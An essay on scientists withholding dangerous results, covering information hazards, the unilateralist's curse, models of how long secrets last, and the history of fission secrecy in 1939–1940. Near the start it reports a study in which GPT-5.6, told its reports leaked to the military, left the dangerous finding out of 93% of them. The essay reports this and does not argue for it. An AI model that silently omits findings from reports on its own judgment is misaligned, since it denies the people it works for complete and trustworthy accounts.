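# Researchers who withhold dangerous ideas, and whether it works

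## What withholding an idea means and how to judge whether it worked

Withholding, or self-censorship, is a researcher's own choice not to publish all or part of a result for fear of what others would do with it. This is a hard choice because scientists earn credit by announcing a finding first. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models the ordinary decision of when to publish as a game in which two researchers have breakthroughs in private. Each decides how long to develop the idea, at the risk that the other publishes first. A researcher who fears misuse can also decide never to publish, but that gives up the credit and may protect nobody, since a rival who soon reaches the same result may not share that fear. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist, faced this problem in 1939 when he urged colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission in journals. AI systems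 can now face it too. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told AI research agents that their reports often leaked to the military, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports.

Withholding differs from several other ways of keeping knowledge out of circulation. Under state classification, a government decides, and the law binds researchers who disagree. But many governments presume that they should leave basic science alone, so the decision about a worrying result often falls to the people who found it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, cite a 1985 American policy under which the products of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Trade secrecy is meant to keep competitors from getting stronger. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, describes how firms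 guard what they know with non-disclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, the finder of a flaw first tells the people who can repair it and tells the public later, once they have had time to act. Researchers can also avoid having a result to hide by giving up a line of work, as the computer scientist Bill Joy urged in 2000 for parts of AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology.

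Few actual cases fit under just one of these headings. An AI company that keeps a training method private both protects its lead and keeps the method from people who might misuse it, and outsiders can rarely tell which motive mattered more. In the 1970s, cryptographers at intelligence agencies made discoveries they were not allowed to publish, whatever they thought of the danger. Such cases are good evidence of how long a secret can last, but weaker evidence of what a researcher's own restraint can achieve, because an employer or a state imposed much of the secrecy.

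### Information hazards

Bostrom coined the general term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when people single out one item among many that are already public, which saves an attacker from having to search for it.

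A researcher who publishes a conclusion but withholds the method addresses only the data hazard. The conclusion is itself an existence hint, a sign that there is something to find, and Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. Silence can also be a hint, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's memoir, the book became a bestseller even though it was rather dull. Lewis and colleagues give graver examples. After Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme.

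How dangerous a result is depends on who reads it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) say publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the result but could not have discovered it. A state laboratory with leading experts may be above the zone because it would find the result anyway, and an amateur may be below it because they could not apply the result. Who benefits also depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight helps highly capable readers, working code helps people with less skill, and the trained weights of an AI model help those who cannot pay for the training. Lewis and colleagues argue that hiding an easily found result gains little if the likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, but may matter more if they are many and unskilled, since most of them might never find it alone.

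### The unilateralist's curse

When several people share a secret, any one of them can reveal it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Any one of several parties can act alone, and each judges independently, and perhaps wrongly, whether the act would do good. Even if all of them care only for the common good, the most optimistic decides for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, vaccine researchers accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think publication too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details spread.

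Suppose that ten groups hold the same dangerous result and each has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. For N groups that each have a chance p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To bring the total for ten groups down to 10%, each would have to reduce its chance to about 1%.

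Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a model of judgement. Each party's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error, and the party publishes if its estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so that publication does harm, and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single party then publishes about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four parties publishes is about 50%, even though none of them is reckless or biased. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for scientists who read the same literature and consult the same advisers. If the ten groups above tend to err together, the chance of publication is between 10% and 65%.

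They propose that each party make itself less likely to act alone. The parties can pool their evidence, though this may spread the information they want to contain. Each can also discount its own view by asking what publication would be worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, this raises the threshold for acting from zero to 0.54 with two parties and to 1 with four, measured in standard deviations of the parties' errors. Or the parties can keep their opinions and defer to a joint decision. American microbiologists did this in mid-1974, when they agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists settled on guidelines.

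Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, had he deferred to colleagues with the same clearance. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures. The critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support the principle. The objection is weaker for dangerous results than for dissent in general, because publication can be delayed but not undone. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* makes the same point about biology, where one well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release such a hazard.

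### How long a secret lasts

The curse concerns people who already have a result. Even if they all keep it secret, others may still be looking for it, which limits what withholding can achieve. The sociologist Robert Merton thought it was normal in science for several people to be able to reach the same discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis that discoveries are, in principle, "potential multiples".

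A simple model estimates how long a withheld result stays secret before independent rediscovery, in which someone else reaches it without getting it from those who hold it. The model assumes that n other groups are working on the problem independently, and that each finds the result at a constant rate of r a year. The probability that one group has still not found it after t years is exp(−rt). Multiplying the probabilities for all n groups gives exp(−nrt), the probability that the result is still secret. Integrating this over all t gives an average of 1/(nr) years before rediscovery. At a rate of 0.25 a year, the average is one year with four groups and four years with one.

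| Other groups, each at 0.25 a year | Average life of the secret | Chance it survives 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| 4 | 1 year | 37% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.4 years | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

Individual cases vary widely around the average. With four groups, half of all such secrets are gone in a little over eight months, but about one in seven lasts more than two years, so a single historical case is weak evidence of the underlying rate. If the result also leaks through its holders, their documents or their products at a rate of k a year, the average life falls to 1/(nr + k).

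The model assumes that rates are constant and groups are independent, but neither assumption holds in real research. Economists long used constant rates to study patent races. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objects that this ignores past work, so a group with five years of effort behind it is no nearer to success than a beginner. Doraszelski instead sets the rate at λu + γz^ψ, where u is current effort, z is the knowledge left over from past effort, and the Greek letters set how much each contributes. Past effort has no effect when γ is zero, but when γ is positive the rate rises as knowledge builds up, and a secret that has lasted for years may not last much longer. Discouragement has the opposite effect. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, model groups that don't know how hard the problem is and that, as they keep failing,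 grow pessimistic, invest less and may quit.

News from outside can reverse that pessimism. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) shows that a rival's success at an intermediate stage puts a firm behind but also signals that the project may be easier than the firm had thought. Announcing a withheld result without its details can encourage other groups in the same way, and may also draw in new ones. If the announcement doubled both the number of groups and each group's rate of discovery, the secret in the four-group example would last three months on average instead of a year.

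Groups that rely on the same tools don't make discoveries independently. If four groups are all waiting for one new instrument, which arrives at a rate of 0.25 a year and gives them the answer at once, the secret lasts four years on average, and then all four find it at the same time. Software security is a current example. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the project's reporting rules as of 2026, requires anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because the security team has seen several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

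### Judging whether withholding worked

Whether a case of withholding worked depends on how long the delay was, whether anyone used that time for defence, what was lost by withholding, and how the secrecy ended. The delay runs from when the researcher would have published to when others had the result anyway. Both dates are hard to establish. Historians often know only when the next group published, and that group may have withheld its finding too, so the gap between publications can overstate the delay. The physicist Joseph Rotblat saw in 1939 that fission could sustain a chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same.

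Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this argument when deciding, and ask which choice they would want the whole field to make. They have a good reason, since if four groups each publish because they expect the other three to, the prediction comes true. The argument still matters when judging afterward whether withholding worked. If a rival published six weeks after the researchers would have, withholding delayed the idea by six weeks, even if the rule they followed was sound.

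Delay is most clearly useful when people use the time to develop protections, and fields differ greatly in how much protection is possible. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks and send it out automatically over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that the computer scientist Matt Blaze published in 2003. Blaze saw no simple and complete remedy except replacing the systems, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings across the world, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are a worse case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Where no defence is in sight, delay only postpones the harm, though that may still be very valuable.

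Withholding an idea can do harm well beyond the researcher's lost credit. Lewis and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to prepare defences and leaves well-meaning scientists exposed to accidents. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. The Australian government judged publication safer largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, but others thought the researchers should never have published it. Secrecy can also be abused, because outsiders cannot check the reasons for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous findings could become a cover for "selective opacity". It proposes that a committee with an independent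 safety reviewer and an outside expert approve each restriction and set a date for reconsidering it.

How a secret ended helps show what the holders could have done differently. If another group found the result unaided, tighter security would have changed nothing. If the result leaked, it probably got out through the holders, their documents or their products. Hints that a result exists are harder to judge, because the holders may have protected every detail and still shortened the search for others by announcing that they had something or by all going silent at once.

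## The failed attempt to keep fission research secret in 1939

A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it in two. This process, called fission, releases energy and a few new neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, each round of fissions is larger than the last, and this chain reaction can drive a power plant or a bomb. Whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released. In the spring of 1939, Leo Szilard and a few friends tried to keep that number from being published.

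### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard had thought of a chain reaction more than five years before anyone knew of fission. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that the idea came to him in September 1933 as he crossed a London street. An element that gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could keep a reaction going. He did not know of such an element, and the one he suspected, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists had published a wrong mass for helium. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934. Under British law an inventor could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so Szilard assigned his to the Admiralty, and it stayed secret until 1949.

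Szilard's own explanation was that he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs and knew what a chain reaction would mean. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks Szilard mainly wanted British officials to examine the idea and pay for research on it, which they did not do (Katja Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). The patent also did not stop others from having the same idea. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau independently thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934 and mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, who later helped start the British bomb project.

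In 1935 Szilard made a more ambitious proposal in a letter to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). He suggested that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted money from the patent. Szilard had predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

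On 21 December 1938, Leo Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the nuclear chain reaction because he could not make the process work. Five weeks later, having heard about fission, he sent a telegram cancelling the letter.

### The letter to Joliot

Physicists who learned of fission could see its implications without Szilard's help. By Ord's account, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. While Szilard was in bed with a fever, Fermi talked about the idea at a meeting in Washington. Newspapers soon wrote about atomic power. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the first printed link between fission and explosives to a popular science magazine of 11 February.

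Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy and was now the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" When Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real.

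Szilard then guessed from the secrecy itself that Joliot was working on fission. A secretary at Columbia had mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris to a visiting physicist, saying that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard was right, though Weart could not establish what the telegram was really about, since Joliot had only just begun his fission experiments.

Szilard wrote to Joliot, with whom he had corresponded before, on 2 February 1939. He explained that if fission released more than one neutron, it might lead to bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Some physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject and to ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. But he called the letter merely a precaution, meant to explain a cable he might send some weeks later.

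Fermi undercut this appeal two days later, probably without meaning to. He wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. The French had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first. No cable arrived from Szilard, and Joliot's collaborator Lew Kowarski later recalled that they assumed the idea had been dropped and "simply published."

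### Telegrams and promises

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris reported in *Nature* on 18 March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the same thing at Columbia on 3 March, and Fermi's group had confirmed it with a different experiment. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and urged him to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay printing.

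Fermi and Szilard then learned of the French paper. Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. He argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, since Columbia could read the French results but the French could not read Columbia's. The argument was weak because Joliot's team could measure the number without help, and did so within three weeks. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who was slow to decide.

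Meanwhile Szilard's friends tried to win over everyone else. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled his close friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot. He proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to record who was first, but that the journals delay printing until they were certain it would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results in manuscript.

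The response was better than Szilard had reason to expect after 1935. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also detected neutrons from uranium, agreed to withhold future papers. The plan also involved the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important physics papers in the United States. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the plan could work, but he drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing anything. By Weart's account, the plan now mainly lacked the agreement of the French.

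Joliot, Halban and Kowarski replied on 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported work of this kind. Szilard answered that the reported work was harmless and asked again whether they would wait. Joliot cabled back that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* a second paper, estimating between three and four neutrons per fission, and the journal printed it on 22 April.

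By then Pegram had decided that Columbia should publish too. He later told Szilard that one reason was Rabi's report that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the results, which Pegram took to mean that they were spreading. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers on 15 April, a month after it received them. Badash and colleagues report that the journal could print urgent papers in about two weeks, so the campaign delayed these by perhaps two weeks.

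### Why Joliot refused

In a letter to Szilard of 19 April, Joliot gave two reasons for his last cable. He agreed with the principle of a pact, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He also said that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained clearly how much energy a chain reaction might release. He wrote that these were his only reasons, but Weart, drawing on the French team's later recollections, adds several more, some better than others.

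One reason for refusing was a belief in open science. Joliot felt strongly about the international fellowship of scientists, as did Bohr, who saw openness as essential to progress. But this belief did not oblige anyone to refuse. Fermi shared it and still agreed to go along with a majority, and Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the idea of an agreement.

The fear of being beaten had a firmer basis. Fermi's letter of 4 February had shown the French that they had a competitor, and he gave no sign in it that he would hold back. A dated manuscript held by a journal would have protected their claim to priority only if their rivals also kept quiet. The Americans had the same worry, and Wigner warned the British physicist Paul Dirac that scientists in the United States might lose out if they alone withheld their results.

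The French also had a financial reason to publish. They hoped to develop industrial nuclear power and thought they would have trouble raising funds if others published the discoveries first. Szilard's plan didn't address this, because a secret paper might settle a later dispute over credit but could hardly help them raise money in 1939.

The French also doubted that everyone would comply. They knew of the scheme only from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and no senior American physicist had written to support it. Their doubt was reasonable but largely mistaken, since the British and American physicists whom Szilard's friends approached did promise to cooperate. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have changed their minds. Joliot's demand for a pact among all capable laboratories was harder to meet because, taken literally, it included laboratories in Germany,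 and the plan was meant to keep the results from them.

The news release caused a misunderstanding. On 24 February, an agency called Science Service had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments give off some seconds after fission, and there are too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. A second release, on 16 March, wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. Anyone in Paris who read it would have thought that the Americans had already published. Szilard explained the difference in his reply, but Joliot still chose to publish, so the mistake probably did not decide the matter. The French were also right that the idea of an explosive chain reaction was already public, since the February release had put the possibility in its headline. The measurement that would show whether to take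 the idea seriously had not yet been made public.

The French also thought no one was likely to build an atomic bomb for many years. They were right about the bombs people then imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium. But a practical bomb needs plutonium, which nobody knew of yet, or a large amount of the rare isotope uranium-235, which nobody had seriously considered separating. The French also doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries could be kept from the Germans. This was their best objection, and by June 1940 German troops had occupied both Copenhagen and Paris.

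Most of these reasons were understandable for one laboratory deciding alone. But the plan needed everyone's cooperation, so Joliot's refusal ended it for all the others, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

### What the April paper set off

The number of neutrons released per fission mattered because it determined what share of them had to split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction. Researchers at Columbia had estimated about two, which meant that more than half had to do so, and a chain reaction looked barely possible. At the 3.5 that the French reported, 29% would be enough. The true value is about 2.5, which requires 40%, so the French figure made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

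Physicists in Germany reacted within days. Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk at Göttingen on a "uranium burner", and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April. Participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany, and Abraham Esau, who headed the conference, banned the export of uranium compounds. Separately, on 24 April, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about the possibility of an explosive. According to Badash and colleagues, when war broke out Germany was the only world power with a military office devoted entirely to the military uses of fission.

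In Britain the paper alarmed George Thomson of Imperial College, and on 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the uranium they could from Belgium. The Belgian mining company had little in stock, but its president agreed to tell Britain of any unusual interest in uranium. The British effort soon slowed because senior scientific advisers doubted that a bomb was possible, and the outbreak of war in September made it easy to turn to other work. New calculations revived the effort in 1940.

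The Soviet case is less certain. The physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant someone could build a bomb that would destroy a city within a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. Weart says only that news of the French work may have helped prompt Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium.

Weart nevertheless credits the French results with prompting official programmes in Britain and Germany, and Badash and colleagues agree that the paper of 22 April spurred the Germans to act. The timing supports them. The March paper had already announced that fission releases neutrons, but the letters and meetings in both countries came in the week after the April estimate. The United States is an exception, because Pegram had put Fermi in touch with the Navy in mid-March on the basis of Columbia's own work. The April paper also explains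 when the British and German programmes began better than how far they got. Britain's nearly lapsed within months, and Germany's ended the war far behind the American one.

### How long the number could have stayed secret

Weart found that only the French group in Paris and the American group at Columbia were carrying out experiments of this kind, which required ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. Both groups wrongly thought that laboratories everywhere were racing to do the experiment. They measured the neutrons almost simultaneously, but if both had kept quiet, the delay would have depended on how soon a third group caught up.

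Other laboratories could have measured the number of neutrons released per fission. Ernest Lawrence wrote to colleagues in February that Luis Alvarez was looking for neutrons from fission at Berkeley. Szilard's friends could probably have reached Berkeley, and Lawrence seems to have heard of their plan in early April, but they could not ask laboratories in Germany or the Soviet Union to join. If two such laboratories had each had an even chance of measuring the number within a year, the secret would have lasted almost nine months on average, under the constant-rate model used earlier for independent rediscovery. It would have had about a 60% chance of lasting from 22 April until war began in September. Nobody knows the real odds, and a leaked manuscript could have ended the secret sooner. Still, a delay of several months was plausible, and after September scientists in Germany, France and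 Britain stopped publishing on fission anyway.

Weart concludes that the effort came "within an inch of success" before it failed disastrously. That fairly describes the negotiations, in which one team's answer decided the outcome, but it is less useful for judging how long the pact would have held. Bohr thought it would be difficult or impossible to keep truly important results from military experts, and said that the matter was already public. Badash and colleagues similarly judge that in the first days after the discovery there was "no chance of suppressing such information". The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote later in 1939 that making a bomb raised no ethical problem because there was no secret, and every large laboratory would get the same results.

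Bohr and Snow were right that the idea of a chain reaction could not be kept secret, since several people had it within days and newspapers soon printed it. Fermi went further, saying in March that nothing remained to be kept secret, and the reaction to the April paper is good evidence that he was wrong. Governments in two countries had not acted on the idea alone, but they began to act once they saw a number that made a chain reaction look likely. Until 7 April, only two teams could have supplied such a number.

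Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* of 2015 summarises her conclusions. Szilard's patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His other attempts were more successful. He led physicists to withhold many sensitive results and seems to have encouraged further secrecy. Overall, he probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the possible outcomes. Grace adds that this may have mattered little, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

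Much of that credit belongs to events after April 1939. Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign had only modest success at the time, but got physicists thinking about weapons and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. Without a pact, each physicist had to decide alone whether to publish. In June 1939 Peierls hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the amount of material a chain reaction needs, because he did not want to draw attention to the subject. He published it once he convinced himself that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely.

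Szilard wrote to Joliot on 5 July that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might still be possible to halt some publications later, as "a sort of second line of defense". Within a year American physicists were withholding some papers in this way.

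## The nuclear papers held back in 1940

When war began in September 1939, physicists in the neutral United States went on publishing about fission almost as freely as before. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium, chaired by Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, would act on secrecy. He suggested to Briggs that young physicists who held papers back should receive extra salary, because they gave up more than colleagues with established reputations. The committee did very little. At its meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended as an observer, suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. The government would do nothing. By then Szilard had already held back a paper of his own.

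### Four papers

The withheld papers all concerned nuclear reactors, which keep a chain reaction going at a steady rate. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. The rare uranium-235 splits readily when slow neutrons strike it, so a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

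Szilard finished his paper in February 1940. He calculated in detail how a reactor would behave and concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. He sent the paper to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. Weart thinks publication would have greatly stimulated reactor research in several countries. In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked closely with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof.

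That spring Anderson and Fermi also measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Using four tons of graphite, they found that a carbon nucleus has an absorption cross-section, or effective target area, of 3.0 millibarns (3.0 × 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). This was low enough to make graphite a promising moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had let the Columbia papers of 1939 go ahead, had second thoughts and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

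In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard his paper "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner had worked out that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and change in several steps into a new element, and he predicted that this element would undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard wrote back that his own reactor paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. No such effort existed yet, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

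### Breit's committee

On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium. This was the first step in the process Turner had predicted. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work on new elements with fission, so they had not weighed the danger of publishing it. Szilard's method of persuading one author at a time could not prevent this kind of mistake, because it depended on someone noticing that a paper was sensitive before it reached the printer.

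British scientists were so annoyed that they protested through their embassy, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy. The protests strengthened the case for a plan that Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already putting into effect. Breit had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner, and that spring, at a meeting of the National Research Council, he had proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals.

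Breit described the reaction in an interview that Weart (1975) recorded in *Gregory Breit*. Some members were sceptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who later admitted to Breit that he had been wrong. Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium but described its subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He wrote to Fermi, Wigner, Urey and others, and trusted them without official clearance. He left out Szilard, against whom there was some prejudice.

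The official American history published in 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the procedure. An editor who doubted whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, directly or through the chairman of the parent committee. Breit usually circulated it to the other members, who included Wigner, Pegram, Briggs and the chemist Harold Urey, and then told the editor their decision. Some papers were judged harmless and published, while sensitive ones went only to a small number of researchers. Participation was voluntary, and the parent committee covered every field of possible military interest.

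Breit also tried to protect the authors' credit. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The editors agreed to the plan, and so did leading scientists who would have refused earlier. As German troops were defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

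Breit's plan had practical advantages over the one that failed when Joliot refused in 1939. The committee worked through the journals' editors, so it could stop a sensitive paper even if its author saw no danger in it. The plan also needed the agreement of only one country, because Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing on fission. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on the subject. Berkeley soon complied too. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that researchers led by Glenn Seaborg discovered plutonium there in December 1940 and submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but that the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

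Secrecy also slowed the Americans. Briggs did not pass on an early draft of a British report that judged a bomb feasible, and Breit was secretive about research on fast neutrons, the kind that matter in a bomb. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* concludes that their caution probably delayed the American bomb project significantly. Wellerstein told Grace that the project sped up only after a British visitor came to find out what had happened to the report and persuaded leading American scientists of its conclusions. These delays came from withholding information from colleagues, which Szilard had not originally planned.

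### Did the carbon secret change the war?

Weart suggests that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, also says the German measurement forced the country to rely on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted.

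Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They sent neutrons through a sphere of graphite bricks made by Siemens and measured the diffusion length L, which describes how far neutrons spread before the graphite absorbs them. The absorption cross-section then follows from

σ_a = 1/(3N²σ_sL²),

where N is the number of atoms per unit of volume and σ_s is the cross-section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus. With L at about 36 centimetres, they calculated 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. To separate the carbon from its impurities they burned some of the graphite and found that the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns. They attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon, with an error of 1 either way. Another German physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite would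 not do unless the uranium was enriched, meaning that it contained more uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, found two reasons why Bothe's figure was too high. Like Fermi, he used a value for σ_s that was about a fifth too low, which raised the result because σ_s is in the denominator. The graphite also contained boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few atoms in a million matter. Much of the boron escaped when the graphite burned, so it was missing from the ash. Fermi had the same problem with American graphite two weeks earlier. Szilard guessed that the boron had boiled off, but a physicist at the National Carbon Company, one of his suppliers, dismissed the idea for much the same reason as Bothe.

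The American figure would have helped Bothe find his mistake. If carbon absorbed only 3.0 millibarns, something else had to account for the other 4.5 he measured. At the modern value for boron, about six boron atoms for every million carbon atoms would be enough. Wilhelm Hanle, who was studying impurities at Göttingen, measured about seven. But Hanle suspected boron without the American paper, and he contradicted Bothe on the point in April 1941, three months after the experiment. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly, perhaps because the German Army was secretive too and passed reports only to people it thought needed them.

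The Army knew about the boron when it reviewed the uranium project in February 1942. It acknowledged in its report that the true figure for carbon was probably lower than Bothe's, but still rejected graphite because it judged that making purer carbon was "practically impossible". Park and colleagues therefore regard the choice of heavy water as a reasonable response to shortages. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values and found that the German graphite was worse than any Fermi considered.

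| Material | Neutron absorption, millibarns | Impurities, as the equivalent amount of boron, parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon's ordinary graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite's product | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer Carbon's graphite | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon's purified graphite, 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

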